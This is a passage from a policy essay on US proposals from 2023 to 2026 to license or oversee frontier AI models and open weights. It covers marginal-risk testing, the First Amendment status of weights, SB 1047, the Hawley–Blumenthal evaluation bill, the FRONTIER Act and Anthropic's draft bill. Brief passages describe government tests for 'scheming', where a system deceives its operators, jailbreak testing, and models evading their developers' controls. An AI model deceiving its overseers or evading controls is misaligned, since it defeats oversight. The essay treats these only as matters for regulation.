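Supporters of licensing could accept nearly all of this. Altman and the white paper proposed licensing future models, so weak evidence about Llama 2 did not refute their proposals. And because a developer can't undo an open release, waiting for proof of harm is riskier than it would be for a hosted model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their test doesn't cover risks nobody has thought of, or determine whether the benefits of a release outweigh its risks.

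This reply is reasonable, but it can't justify restrictions indefinitely. If a lack of evidence never counts against a license, developers could never show that a model is safe enough to publish. The white paper's monitoring period of perhaps 12 months partly avoided this problem by giving them a way out of the restrictions.

OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss came closer to measuring marginal risk properly, because it compared the model with both hosted and open models. For that release, the evidence favored the critics of restriction. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, reports that most evaluations still don't include such systematic comparisons.

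The result can also depend on what the open model is compared with. Suppose an open model can help with a biological weapon about as well as a hosted model released nine months earlier. The open release gives attackers something new if the hosted model's safeguards work, but adds little if attackers can easily get around them. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warned against assuming that hosted models are safe. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* would require the most intensive testing for open models that are more capable than the best closed ones. That is a sensible priority, but an open model below that threshold could still be dangerous if the closed models have good safeguards.

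Comparing each release only with earlier open models could also miss the gradual build-up of risk that OpenAI's researchers warned about. A regulator could avoid this by also comparing new models with a fixed baseline, such as what a person could do with a search engine in 2023. It would then have to decide whether to allow a model that was dangerous by that standard but hardly worse than one already on the internet. Banning it would do little good, but approving it would mean the test no longer limited total risk.

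### Code, weights and the First Amendment

Tim Sweeney, chief executive of the video game company Epic Games, objected to Altman's proposal on constitutional grounds. According to BigDATAwire, he wrote that requiring a government license to write code was as "abhorrent" as letting the government decide who may write or speak. Lawyers call such a rule a prior restraint because it blocks publication in advance instead of punishing it afterward. American courts are generally hostile to prior restraints.

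The best precedents for Sweeney's view concern encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, an academic, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The government treated encryption software as a munition that nobody could export without a license, and Bernstein complained that he could not freely publish his work in journals or discuss it online. A federal district court ruled in 1996 that his source code was speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court also ruled for him, in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, partly because the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion.

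The panel's ruling is no longer binding. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules before the court could decide it again. *Junger v. Daley* (2000) concerned a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it said judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

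People write and read source code, which a program then turns into object code, a set of instructions for a machine. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that weights are more like object code than source code, because nobody communicates ideas by discussing billions of numbers one at a time. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, but not the weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, makes a similar distinction. Mark and Scher favor restricting dangerous models, but they also discuss the opposing arguments.

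One of those arguments is that a language model's function is to produce language, so a court can't neatly separate what the model does from what it expresses. Publishing weights with a research paper so that others can check the results is also closer to what Bernstein did than releasing a commercial product is. The Abundance Institute told NTIA in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024), a digital rights group, said more cautiously that the government might need to tailor its rules on open models to satisfy the First Amendment.

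Even if weights aren't speech, users might claim a right to receive what a model writes. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) reject this claim in *Intentionally Unintentional*, arguing that a model has no intentions and its output is therefore not speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a person who uses a model to express something, much as it protects someone who uses any other tool. Their view seems more persuasive for a person writing a political leaflet with a chatbot. It is less clear that this protection gives anyone a right to a copy of the weights, particularly if a hosted model could help write the same leaflet.

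Even if the courts decided that weights were protected, a license could be constitutional. Mark and Scher distinguish between a direct ban on publishing particular information, which courts almost never allow, and a licensing system with proper safeguards. Unless the rules regulate only the time, place and manner of speech, such a system needs clear standards and prompt decisions. Applicants must be able to appeal to a court, and the government must justify a refusal.

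The 2023 proposals would have had trouble meeting these requirements. Blumenthal and Hawley did not define the models their license would cover, and a broad principle that models must be "safe and secure" would leave officials a lot of discretion. A 12-month monitoring period is too long to count as prompt. The burden of proof would cause the most difficulty. The proposals generally expected developers to show that a model was safe, but this rule would require the government to show why the developer should not publish it.

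Much would also depend on whether a court thought the license restricted speech because of its content. A compute threshold does not depend on what a model can discuss, so the government would have a fairly good chance of defending it. A test of whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon is much closer to a rule about content. If a court treated it as one, the government would have to show that the rule served a compelling interest and was narrowly tailored to it. Mark and Scher think the government could succeed, because in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) the Supreme Court let it forbid even training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to prove that the groups in that case were about to attack the United States.

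Courts have upheld other restrictions on software because of what it does. The Second Circuit, for example, upheld a registration requirement for people selling a program that gave investors trading instructions. Other courts have allowed restrictions on computer files that help people make untraceable guns. These cases suggest that the free speech objection does not rule out licensing, although a badly written law could easily fail. Mark and Scher doubt that weights are speech, but they still advise lawmakers to assume that courts will give AI models strong protection.

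No court appears to have decided whether a license to publish model weights would violate the First Amendment. Mark and Scher noted in September 2025 that the Supreme Court had never ruled on whether software is speech, and *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) still treated the status of weights as an open question in April 2026. Later that year Dean Ball, who had proposed regulating large AI developers instead of particular models, called for lawsuits to establish that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression. In a comment that thezvi quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Ball asked who besides the AI companies would have legal standing to sue, and warned that the national security implications would make such cases hard to win.

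## Later bills that kept or dropped the license, 2024 to 2026

Blumenthal and Hawley dropped the license when they finally wrote a bill in September 2025. Most other lawmakers who took up frontier AI in those years also preferred giving the government power to stop dangerous models over requiring developers to get permission first. But licensing had serious supporters in early 2024, and a senator proposed it again in December 2026.

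### Two licensing plans from April 2024

The Center for AI Policy, which had praised the senators' framework, published a model bill in April 2024, hoping that a member of Congress would adopt it. The bill would have created a Frontier AI Systems Administration to sort AI systems into tiers of concern, and developers would have needed a permit for the more dangerous ones. The group's announcement, which thezvi quotes in *RTFB*, argued that the government "must be prepared to intervene rapidly in an AI-related emergency". Rapid intervention does little once weights are published, so for open models the agency would have had to rely almost entirely on the permit. Nobody in Congress appears to have introduced the bill.

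Four senators published a licensing framework the same month: the Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, the Democrat Jack Reed, and Angus King, an independent. Like Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, it was only an outline, but much clearer about weights. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or meant for biology, chemistry, cybersecurity or nuclear technology. Developers would have had to notify an oversight body before training such a model and get a license before releasing it.

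The license would have had tiers: a low-risk model could get a license for open-source release, while a riskier one might get a license only for vetted customers or limited public use. The tiers resemble the risk levels in the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues, but the senators offered developers an explicit license to publish. Licensing frontier models therefore does not have to mean restricting them to hosted access. The senators did not specify what evidence would qualify a model for the most permissive tier, which would have determined how many developers got it.

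The academic's small open-source pandemic model that Brad Smith imagined in 2023 would have fallen far below their compute threshold, although its purpose would have qualified.

In December 2024 the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. It proposed an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to review safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers. Developers would have to pass the review before deployment, which is very close to a license, although the senators no longer used that word. The bill lapsed about two weeks later, when that Congress ended and Romney left the Senate.

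### California's shutdown duty

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers could have released these models without permission, but they would have had to write and follow a safety plan. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Developers would have judged that risk themselves, and the state attorney general could have sued those that judged it badly.

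The bill also required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". An early definition covered copies and altered versions on computers in the possession of "a person", which could have meant anyone's computer. No open-weight developer could have complied under that reading. Wiener narrowed the duty to copies that the developer controlled, so a company that had published its weights would have had to be able to shut down only its own copies.

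That amendment removed the most direct threat to open weights, but the original developer would still have been responsible for most altered copies. Responsibility would have passed to whoever altered the model only if they fine-tuned it using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent at least $10 million doing so. That many operations is about four-fifths of what Meta needed to train Llama 3.1 405B, and hardly anyone uses that much compute for fine-tuning.

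Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the most expensive models when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but does not require them to get a license or be able to shut down their models.

### What Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025

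Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on the day Newsom signed SB 53. Their bill would set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the Department of Energy within 90 days of becoming law. It would apply to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The energy secretary could propose a different definition of covered systems, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution.

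The developer of such a system would have to participate in the program and, if asked, give the department whatever materials the program needed. These could include the code, the training data, the weights and details of how the developer trained the model. Nobody could deploy an advanced system without meeting both requirements. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day.

The department would offer classified tests for dangers such as weaponization, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", in which a system deceives its operators. Its testers would have to use jailbreaking techniques at least as strong as those they expected in the real world. Each developer would get a formal report on the risks.

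Some of the definitions are very broad. A "loss-of-control scenario", for example, includes any case in which an AI system behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, this covers a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200. The department would have to decide which failures were serious, and two evaluators could report very different levels of risk for the same model.

### Is it a license?

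Under the definitions used for the 2023 proposals, the bill creates a registration requirement rather than a license, because the department could not refuse permission to deploy. A developer that handed over everything required and took part in the tests could deploy a model even if the department called it extremely dangerous in its report. The department could recommend containment measures, but the bill does not require the developer to adopt them or to wait for the tests to finish before release. The disclosure requirements are unusually heavy for registration, and the fine is unusually large.

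The bill mentions licensing only as something to consider later. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on standards, certification and "licensing requirements". The secretary would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalization. Congress would need to pass another law before any of this took effect. The testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

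Outside readers disagreed about how strong the bill was. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's supportive analysis, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), treats it as disclosure before deployment, which would prepare Congress to act later. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* refers to "pre-market approvals", but the bill provides for no approval. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) is more accurate. It accepts that the department would get no regulatory power over developers, but argues that compulsory disclosure with a penalty makes the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation.

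The department might have turned its role into something like a license in two ways. The bill sets no limit on how often officials could ask for materials and no deadline for them to be satisfied, so a slow or hostile department could hold up a release by continuing to ask. The bill also does not define "participate". If officials decided that participation meant waiting for the tests to end, a developer would have to wait or risk a fine of $1 million a day. The developer would have a decent argument in court, since the bill only tells the department to "offer" testing, but few companies would want to risk the fine to make it.

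Because officials would have no formal discretion to refuse, the bill would probably be easier to defend against a free speech challenge than the senators' 2023 plan. That defense would be weaker if the department used open-ended requests for information to delay publication.

### Weights under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Under the new bill, posting a file of weights counts as deployment, a question the 2023 framework left open. The bill defines "deploy" as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a system "outside the custody of the developer", and it explicitly includes open-source releases.

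The bill's coverage of hosted models is now less certain than its coverage of open weights. A company that hosts a model lets customers use it but keeps it in its own custody, so the company could argue that it had not provided access to anything outside that custody. The senators clearly did not intend to exempt hosted models. In the press release from the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley (2025), *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, Blumenthal complained about AI companies rushing unsafe products to market, and most of those products were hosted. But if a court accepted the argument, the bill would restrict open weights and not hosted products such as ChatGPT.

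Otherwise the bill is quite permissive of open weights. An open-weight developer could meet all its requirements, since none of them can be met only by a host. Handing over the weights would be a smaller concession for such a developer than for OpenAI, because it was about to publish them anyway, though it might still want to keep its code and training data private.

With access to an open model's weights, the department could also run the kind of worst-case test that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. Officials could then warn Congress, but they could not stop the developer from publishing the model.

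The bill might have been harder on people who build on open weights, because its definition of a developer includes anyone who "owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced system for use in commerce. A startup that fine-tuned a downloaded model above the threshold could have the same duties and minimum fine as the company that trained it, but might not have the training data that the department wanted to see. The definition fills a gap in the 2023 framework, but the bill has no exemption for small companies or researchers. It would not have covered most of the major open-weight models available when the senators introduced it, since Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 were both below 10^26 operations.

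In its analysis, MIRI regrets that the bill does not require disclosure before training or before a company uses a model internally. This is true of the ban, which applies only to deployment, but the duty to provide materials may start earlier, because the bill defines a developer to include someone who takes steps to begin a training run. The department would still have to know about the run to ask for materials, and the bill does not require developers to announce one.

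As of June 2026, LegisLetter's record of the bill, *S. 2938*, lists no action after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it.

### The FRONTIER Act and its licensed inspectors

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House in July 2026. The bill came out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, notes that only seven weeks passed between the draft and the bill. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists two more sponsors from each party.

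The bill would have the Commerce Department license independent verification organizations, and the largest developers would have to hire one. To get a license, an organization would need to show that it was independent of the AI industry and that its methods were adequate. It could lose the license if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough. Developers themselves would not need approval to release a model.

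Their duties depend on their size. The threshold is again 10^26 operations, and the money is counted over three years:

| Developer of a model above the threshold | Main duties |
| --- | --- |
| Any | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, and register with the Commerce Department |
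| Very large: revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed inspector, which reports at least every six months |

Under this bill, a large developer would need a current registration statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, but the statement would cover only the company's identity, offices, owners and contacts. Officials would publish a list of registered companies and could not refuse to register one because its model was dangerous. The fine for failing to register would be $10,000 a day, a hundredth of the minimum in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

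The bill would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model if its development, deployment or internal use presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain causes count, such as help with weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading control. An inspector that found such a risk to be imminent would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours.

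Most of the 2023 proposals put the burden of proof on the developer, but the FRONTIER Act lets a developer go ahead unless the government can show in writing why the developer must stop.

### How the FRONTIER Act handles weights

To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. This covers both hosted access and open weights. Giving someone a model mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, so a company could share the weights with outside testers before deploying the model.

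Publishing the weights of a previously hosted model counts as a "substantial modification" if it calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and the developer would then have to publish a new report. This fits the staged release that Seger and colleagues recommended. The framework's security rules apply only to "nonpublic" weights, so the sponsors evidently expected some weights to be public.

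The weakness is that a developer may publish its report "concurrently with" the model, so the report and the weights could go online at the same time. The secretary could order the company to shut down a hosted model the next day, but that would probably be too late for an open one. An inspector may examine a company's unreleased models and so might warn of a danger before release, but only very large developers need an inspector. A young company with $2 billion of investment and almost no revenue could publish the weights of a very capable model without an inspector or even a safety framework, because those requirements apply only to developers that meet both the revenue and the spending tests.

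An emergency order would apply to models made by modifying the weights, including by fine-tuning, unless the secretary decided otherwise. But it would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who know about the order and act in concert with them. A stranger who had downloaded the weights and was running the model alone would not obviously belong to any of these groups.

The bill's test of marginal risk also excludes information that people could find in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore could not excuse a dangerous release by saying that a rival's chatbot already gave the same instructions. This would help with the gradual build-up of risk that OpenAI's researchers described. The bill isn't quite consistent, though, because its definition of help with weapons covers only "assistance that is not publicly available",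 so a developer could argue that an earlier open-weight model had already made the assistance public.

Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, the opposite of what Anderljung and colleagues had suggested. Unless Congress amends the law, its reach can only shrink relative to what models can do. This favors open-weight developers, who often try to get good performance from less compute.

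House leaders referred the July bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed it there in September.

### Blocking a model in an emergency

Several other proposals in 2026 would have let developers release models by default while giving the government power to intervene. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), published the same day that Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill, described one from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. This resembles SB 1047's shutdown duty, except that the government would decide when a model must be shut down. The company could not carry out such an order on weights it had already published.

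In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which cites Reuters. The duty of care could matter to open-weight developers as much as the blocking power. If a court found that reasonable care included keeping control of a dangerous model, publishing its weights could be a breach even if no official had forbidden it.

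Anthropic circulated its own draft, which Politico obtained in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine companies and their models, and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The draft would also override some state laws.

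The figures match those in the FRONTIER Act, but the list of causes is shorter and omits, for example, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Evaluators would only have to register, whereas the House bill would require inspectors to get a license and prove their independence.

The draft falls far short of the compulsory tests before release that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the Senate for in July 2023. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they already were. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the proposals as "sensible policies", but by 20 October the company had said it would revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

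A requirement that the risk be imminent suits hosted models much better than open weights. With a hosted model, the government can wait for evidence of a specific danger and still act in time. The danger from an open release may take months to appear, because someone must first download the model, remove its safeguards and learn how to use it. On the day of publication, the secretary might find a serious risk but struggle to call it imminent. By the time the risk was clearly imminent, the weights would already be public and it would be too late to block their release. Congress could fix this by letting officials treat irreversible release as a reason to act earlier, but that would move the law back toward a license for open weights.

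### Three bills in December 2026

On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the act would include safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. States could adopt stronger rules. The same three members released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The draft is for comment and is not yet a bill before the House.

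The next day Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. Trahan also has a new version of the FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte, though she says they are still talking. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. All would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

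| Proposal | Before a model's release | Who tests it | Sponsors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MONITOR Act | The developer needs approval | Independent organizations | A Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The model must meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary can block it | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Two Democrats and a Republican |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | Independent organizations | A Democrat |

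Schiff's bill is the clearest return to the licensing proposed in 2023. Hashim and colleagues call it "a full-on licensing regime" and think it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration was already doing. The liberal think tank Center for American Progress makes a similar point about the administration's voluntary framework in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

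According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would not require federal permission to publish a model in the way the MONITOR Act would, because a developer could release a model that met the standards unless the secretary intervened. But with mandatory standards and government evaluators inside the company, a developer would be unlikely to publish a model over the evaluators' objections. For open weights, this would come close to a deployment license. The act would also apply earlier in a model's development than most of the 2023 plans, since the evaluators would test models before companies deployed them internally.

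The draft would go beyond licensing by allowing CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, to limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities or the resources they put into development. A developer whose current model is safe could still have to slow down work on the next one. Hashim and colleagues think such limits could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Like the liability rule in the 2023 framework, this could discourage open releases if it covers copies running on other people's computers. Limiting liability to models the developer controls would avoid this, but would also give companies a reason to publish a risky model instead of hosting it.

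None of these proposals has become law. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, both versions of the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act will all lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. The SAFE AI Act's emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most of its other measures would begin only after 18 months. If open models continue to trail hosted ones by the 6 to 12 months that Casper and colleagues report, anyone will be able to download a model as capable as today's most advanced hosted models before those measures apply.

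## Why none of the 2023 schemes was enacted

Congress never voted on any of the licensing schemes from 2023. Most of the events that bear on the reasons happened in the 16 months after Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 8 September 2023 | Blumenthal and Hawley publish their licensing framework |
| 13 September 2023 | Senate leaders hold the first of nine "AI Insight Forums" |
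| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which makes companies report on very large models |
| 15 November 2023 | Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduce a bill based on self-certification |
| April 2024 | Romney, Reed, Moran and King publish a second licensing framework |
| 15 May 2024 | The senators who ran the forums publish a policy roadmap |
| 30 July 2024 | NTIA advises the government to monitor open weights, not restrict them |
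| 31 July 2024 | The Senate Commerce Committee approves the Thune–Klobuchar bill |
| 29 September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047 |
| 18 December 2024 | The Commerce Committee formally sends the Thune–Klobuchar bill to the full Senate |
| 3 January 2025 | That Congress ends, and the bills it has not passed lapse |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's order, and DeepSeek releases R1 |

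### No licensing bill to vote on

Nobody had written the licensing proposals into a bill, so Congress had no license to enact. Altman and Smith wanted a new agency but left lawmakers to design it. Anderljung and colleagues did not say which agency should be in charge, and they admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too vague for a law. Blumenthal and Hawley's outline was about 500 words long and had no threshold. By comparison, the Thune–Klobuchar bill filled 123 pages by December 2024, counting the original text and the committee's replacement.

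The lack of bill text explains why there was no vote in the fall of 2023, but it is a weaker explanation for 2024. Drafting was evidently possible for anyone who made it a priority, since the Center for AI Policy had written a model bill by April, seven months after the framework, and Romney and his colleagues introduced a bill for something very close to a license that December.

A precise bill would also have forced choices that the outline avoided. Covering Llama 2 would have given Meta a clear reason to oppose the bill, while exempting the model would have required Blumenthal and Hawley to explain why they had complained so strongly about the weaker LLaMA. The lack of a bill was therefore probably a result of limited support as well as a cause of failure.

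### Schumer's forums and the Senate roadmap

Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic Senate majority leader, had his own plan for AI legislation. He formed the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group with Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. They arranged three briefings for senators in the summer of 2023 and nine forums that fall, with more than 150 experts in all.

The first forum took place the day after Blumenthal and Hawley's hearing with Smith. Smith and Altman, two leading supporters of licensing, attended. So did the chief executives of two leading publishers of open weights, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face.

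The roadmap took another eight months and did not propose a license. The working group encouraged companies to test their systems thoroughly and "not to release AI systems that cannot meet industry standards", which left both the standards and the decision to industry. It asked Senate committees to work out when the law should require an evaluation before deployment, and to investigate the differences between closed and open-source releases. The 2023 licensing proposals had been meant to answer these questions. The group was more specific about money, calling for the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defense.

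The group also asked committees to consider when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as the Energy Department does with information about nuclear weapons. This could have been stricter than a license, since a developer could hardly publish the weights of a classified model. But the group again asked only for a framework and proposed no threshold.

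Schumer intended committees to turn the roadmap into separate bills rather than a single law, beginning with subjects such as AI in elections. He said the Senate would not wait for "one huge comprehensive plan" (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*, 2024). The law firm Mintz judged comprehensive legislation unlikely before that Congress ended (*Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda*, 2024).

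The Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, still wanted licensing for the most advanced general-purpose systems. It warned that leaving the details to committees could delay a law until it was too late to be effective. The worry was reasonable, because half the time between the senators' framework and the end of that Congress had passed when the roadmap came out, and the other half included a presidential election.

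Schumer's process explains much of the delay, but not why licensing was dropped. The roadmap did not prevent a committee from adopting a license, and the working group favored rules based on a model's capabilities, as Altman had.

Part of the difficulty was that no committee was clearly responsible for AI. The working group wrote that AI "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee". Blumenthal and Hawley led a Judiciary subcommittee, while Thune and Klobuchar worked through the Commerce Committee. When Blumenthal and Hawley introduced their own bill in 2025, the Senate referred it to Commerce. There is little evidence that the two committees fought over licensing in 2023, but it is clearer that the senators most committed to licensing did not control the committee most likely to handle it.

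### The Thune–Klobuchar alternative

Thune, then the Senate's second-ranking Republican, was working on an alternative before the framework came out. Axios' *Thune readies AI certification bill* (2023) reported in July that he was showing colleagues a draft under which companies would test and certify their own systems. His spokesman said this was better than licensing because it would create fewer bottlenecks in the federal government and allow more innovation. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who had argued against licensing at the May hearing, praised the draft.

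In September Thune contrasted his bill with the "more heavy-handed regulatory approaches" he expected from Schumer, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump (2023). Schumer's roadmap turned out to be less demanding than Thune's bill.

Three Republicans and three Democrats, all members of the Commerce Committee, introduced the bill in November. In Senator John Thune's office's *Thune, Klobuchar Lead Commerce Committee Colleagues in Introducing Bipartisan AI Bill* (2023), Thune listed limiting government intervention among its aims. Its strictest rules were for "critical-impact" AI, which in the July draft meant systems for biometric identification, critical infrastructure or criminal justice, or systems that affected fundamental rights. Certification would work like this:

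1. The Commerce Department writes a plan for testing and certifying these systems and submits it to Congress and an advisory committee.
2. The department then issues standards, after taking public comments.
3. Companies that deploy such systems certify that they meet the standards.
4. A company that finds it has broken a standard reports this to the department with a plan for fixing the problem.

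The bill also required each company to assess a critical-impact system's risks, but unlike a license, it let the company release the system before the department had received a report. Under the committee's version, printed in December (U.S. Congress, 2024), a company had to complete the assessment at least 30 days before release and then had up to 90 days to send the department its report. A company that finished exactly 30 days before release could therefore report 60 days after it.

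The department could not have used the report's contents as grounds to forbid a release. It could have fined a company up to $300,000 or twice the value of the product, whichever was greater. It could have banned a company from deploying such systems only if the company had broken the law intentionally.

The bill would have been quite permissive toward open weights, because most of its duties fell on whoever deployed a system for a critical purpose. If an electric utility had downloaded Llama 2 to help run the power grid, it would have had to assess the risks. Meta's main duty would have been to supply information if it had agreed to provide the utility with technology or services. The bill's main rules would not have covered someone using the same weights to write malware at home.

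The Commerce Committee approved the bill in July 2024, according to *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (Office of Senator John Thune, 2024). But it did not formally send the bill to the full Senate until 18 December, about two weeks before that Congress ended, and the bill lapsed.

A much milder bill also failed to become law, despite having sponsors from both parties, the backing of a senior Republican and praise from a large technology company. This is good evidence that strictness was not the only reason licensing failed. The milder bill may have drawn support away from licensing, particularly among Republicans, but that cannot explain why Congress enacted neither.

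### Biden's executive order and the NTIA report

Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023, while the Senate was still holding its forums. The order used the Defense Production Act to make companies that were developing, or planning to develop, very powerful models report to the government on their training runs, how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of their safety tests.

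Until the commerce secretary set more detailed criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower. The lower threshold partly addressed the case Smith had described in September, in which a small model could help someone create a pandemic virus.

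The order also covered owners of large computing clusters, with a threshold of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster at that threshold would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations.

These duties closely resembled the reporting rules Matheny had suggested in April, but the order left out his licensing requirement. A company that made the required reports could still publish the weights, so the order amounted only to registration. It probably could not have gone much further, since creating a new agency with the power to refuse permission would have required an act of Congress.

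The order also told the Commerce Department to study open weights, and the department's NTIA carried out the study. It asked for public comments in February 2024 and published its report on 30 July, according to Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). NTIA concluded that it had too little evidence about marginal risk to justify restricting the weights of the models it studied. It wanted the government to monitor the risks and gain the expertise to judge them, so that the government could restrict some future models if their dangers clearly outweighed their benefits. In its fact sheet, NTIA (2024) described its recommendations as supporting the wide availability of powerful models' key components.

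The report came almost eleven months after Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, so it does not explain why they had not written a bill by the end of 2023. It was about model weights, so a license for hosted models would have been compatible with it. But from July 2024, the government's own experts advised against the part of licensing that would have affected open weights most.

The executive order may have made a law seem less urgent, since the government was already receiving information about the largest models, but later events suggest it was not a major cause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. If the order had been the main obstacle, revoking it should have led to a new push for legislation. But Hawley and Blumenthal did not introduce their evaluation bill until eight months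 later, and by then they had dropped the license.

### What companies asked for

AI companies were divided over licensing. OpenAI and Microsoft had publicly asked for it, IBM wanted rules on how AI is used, and Meta was publishing weights that a strict license might have kept private. IBM also supported the alternatives. Montgomery had praised Thune's draft, and *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) reported that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, commended Schumer's roadmap, which otherwise had a poor reception.

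Because of these disagreements, senators had several plans to choose from, each backed by a large company. A senator could therefore vote against licensing without appearing to oppose regulation.

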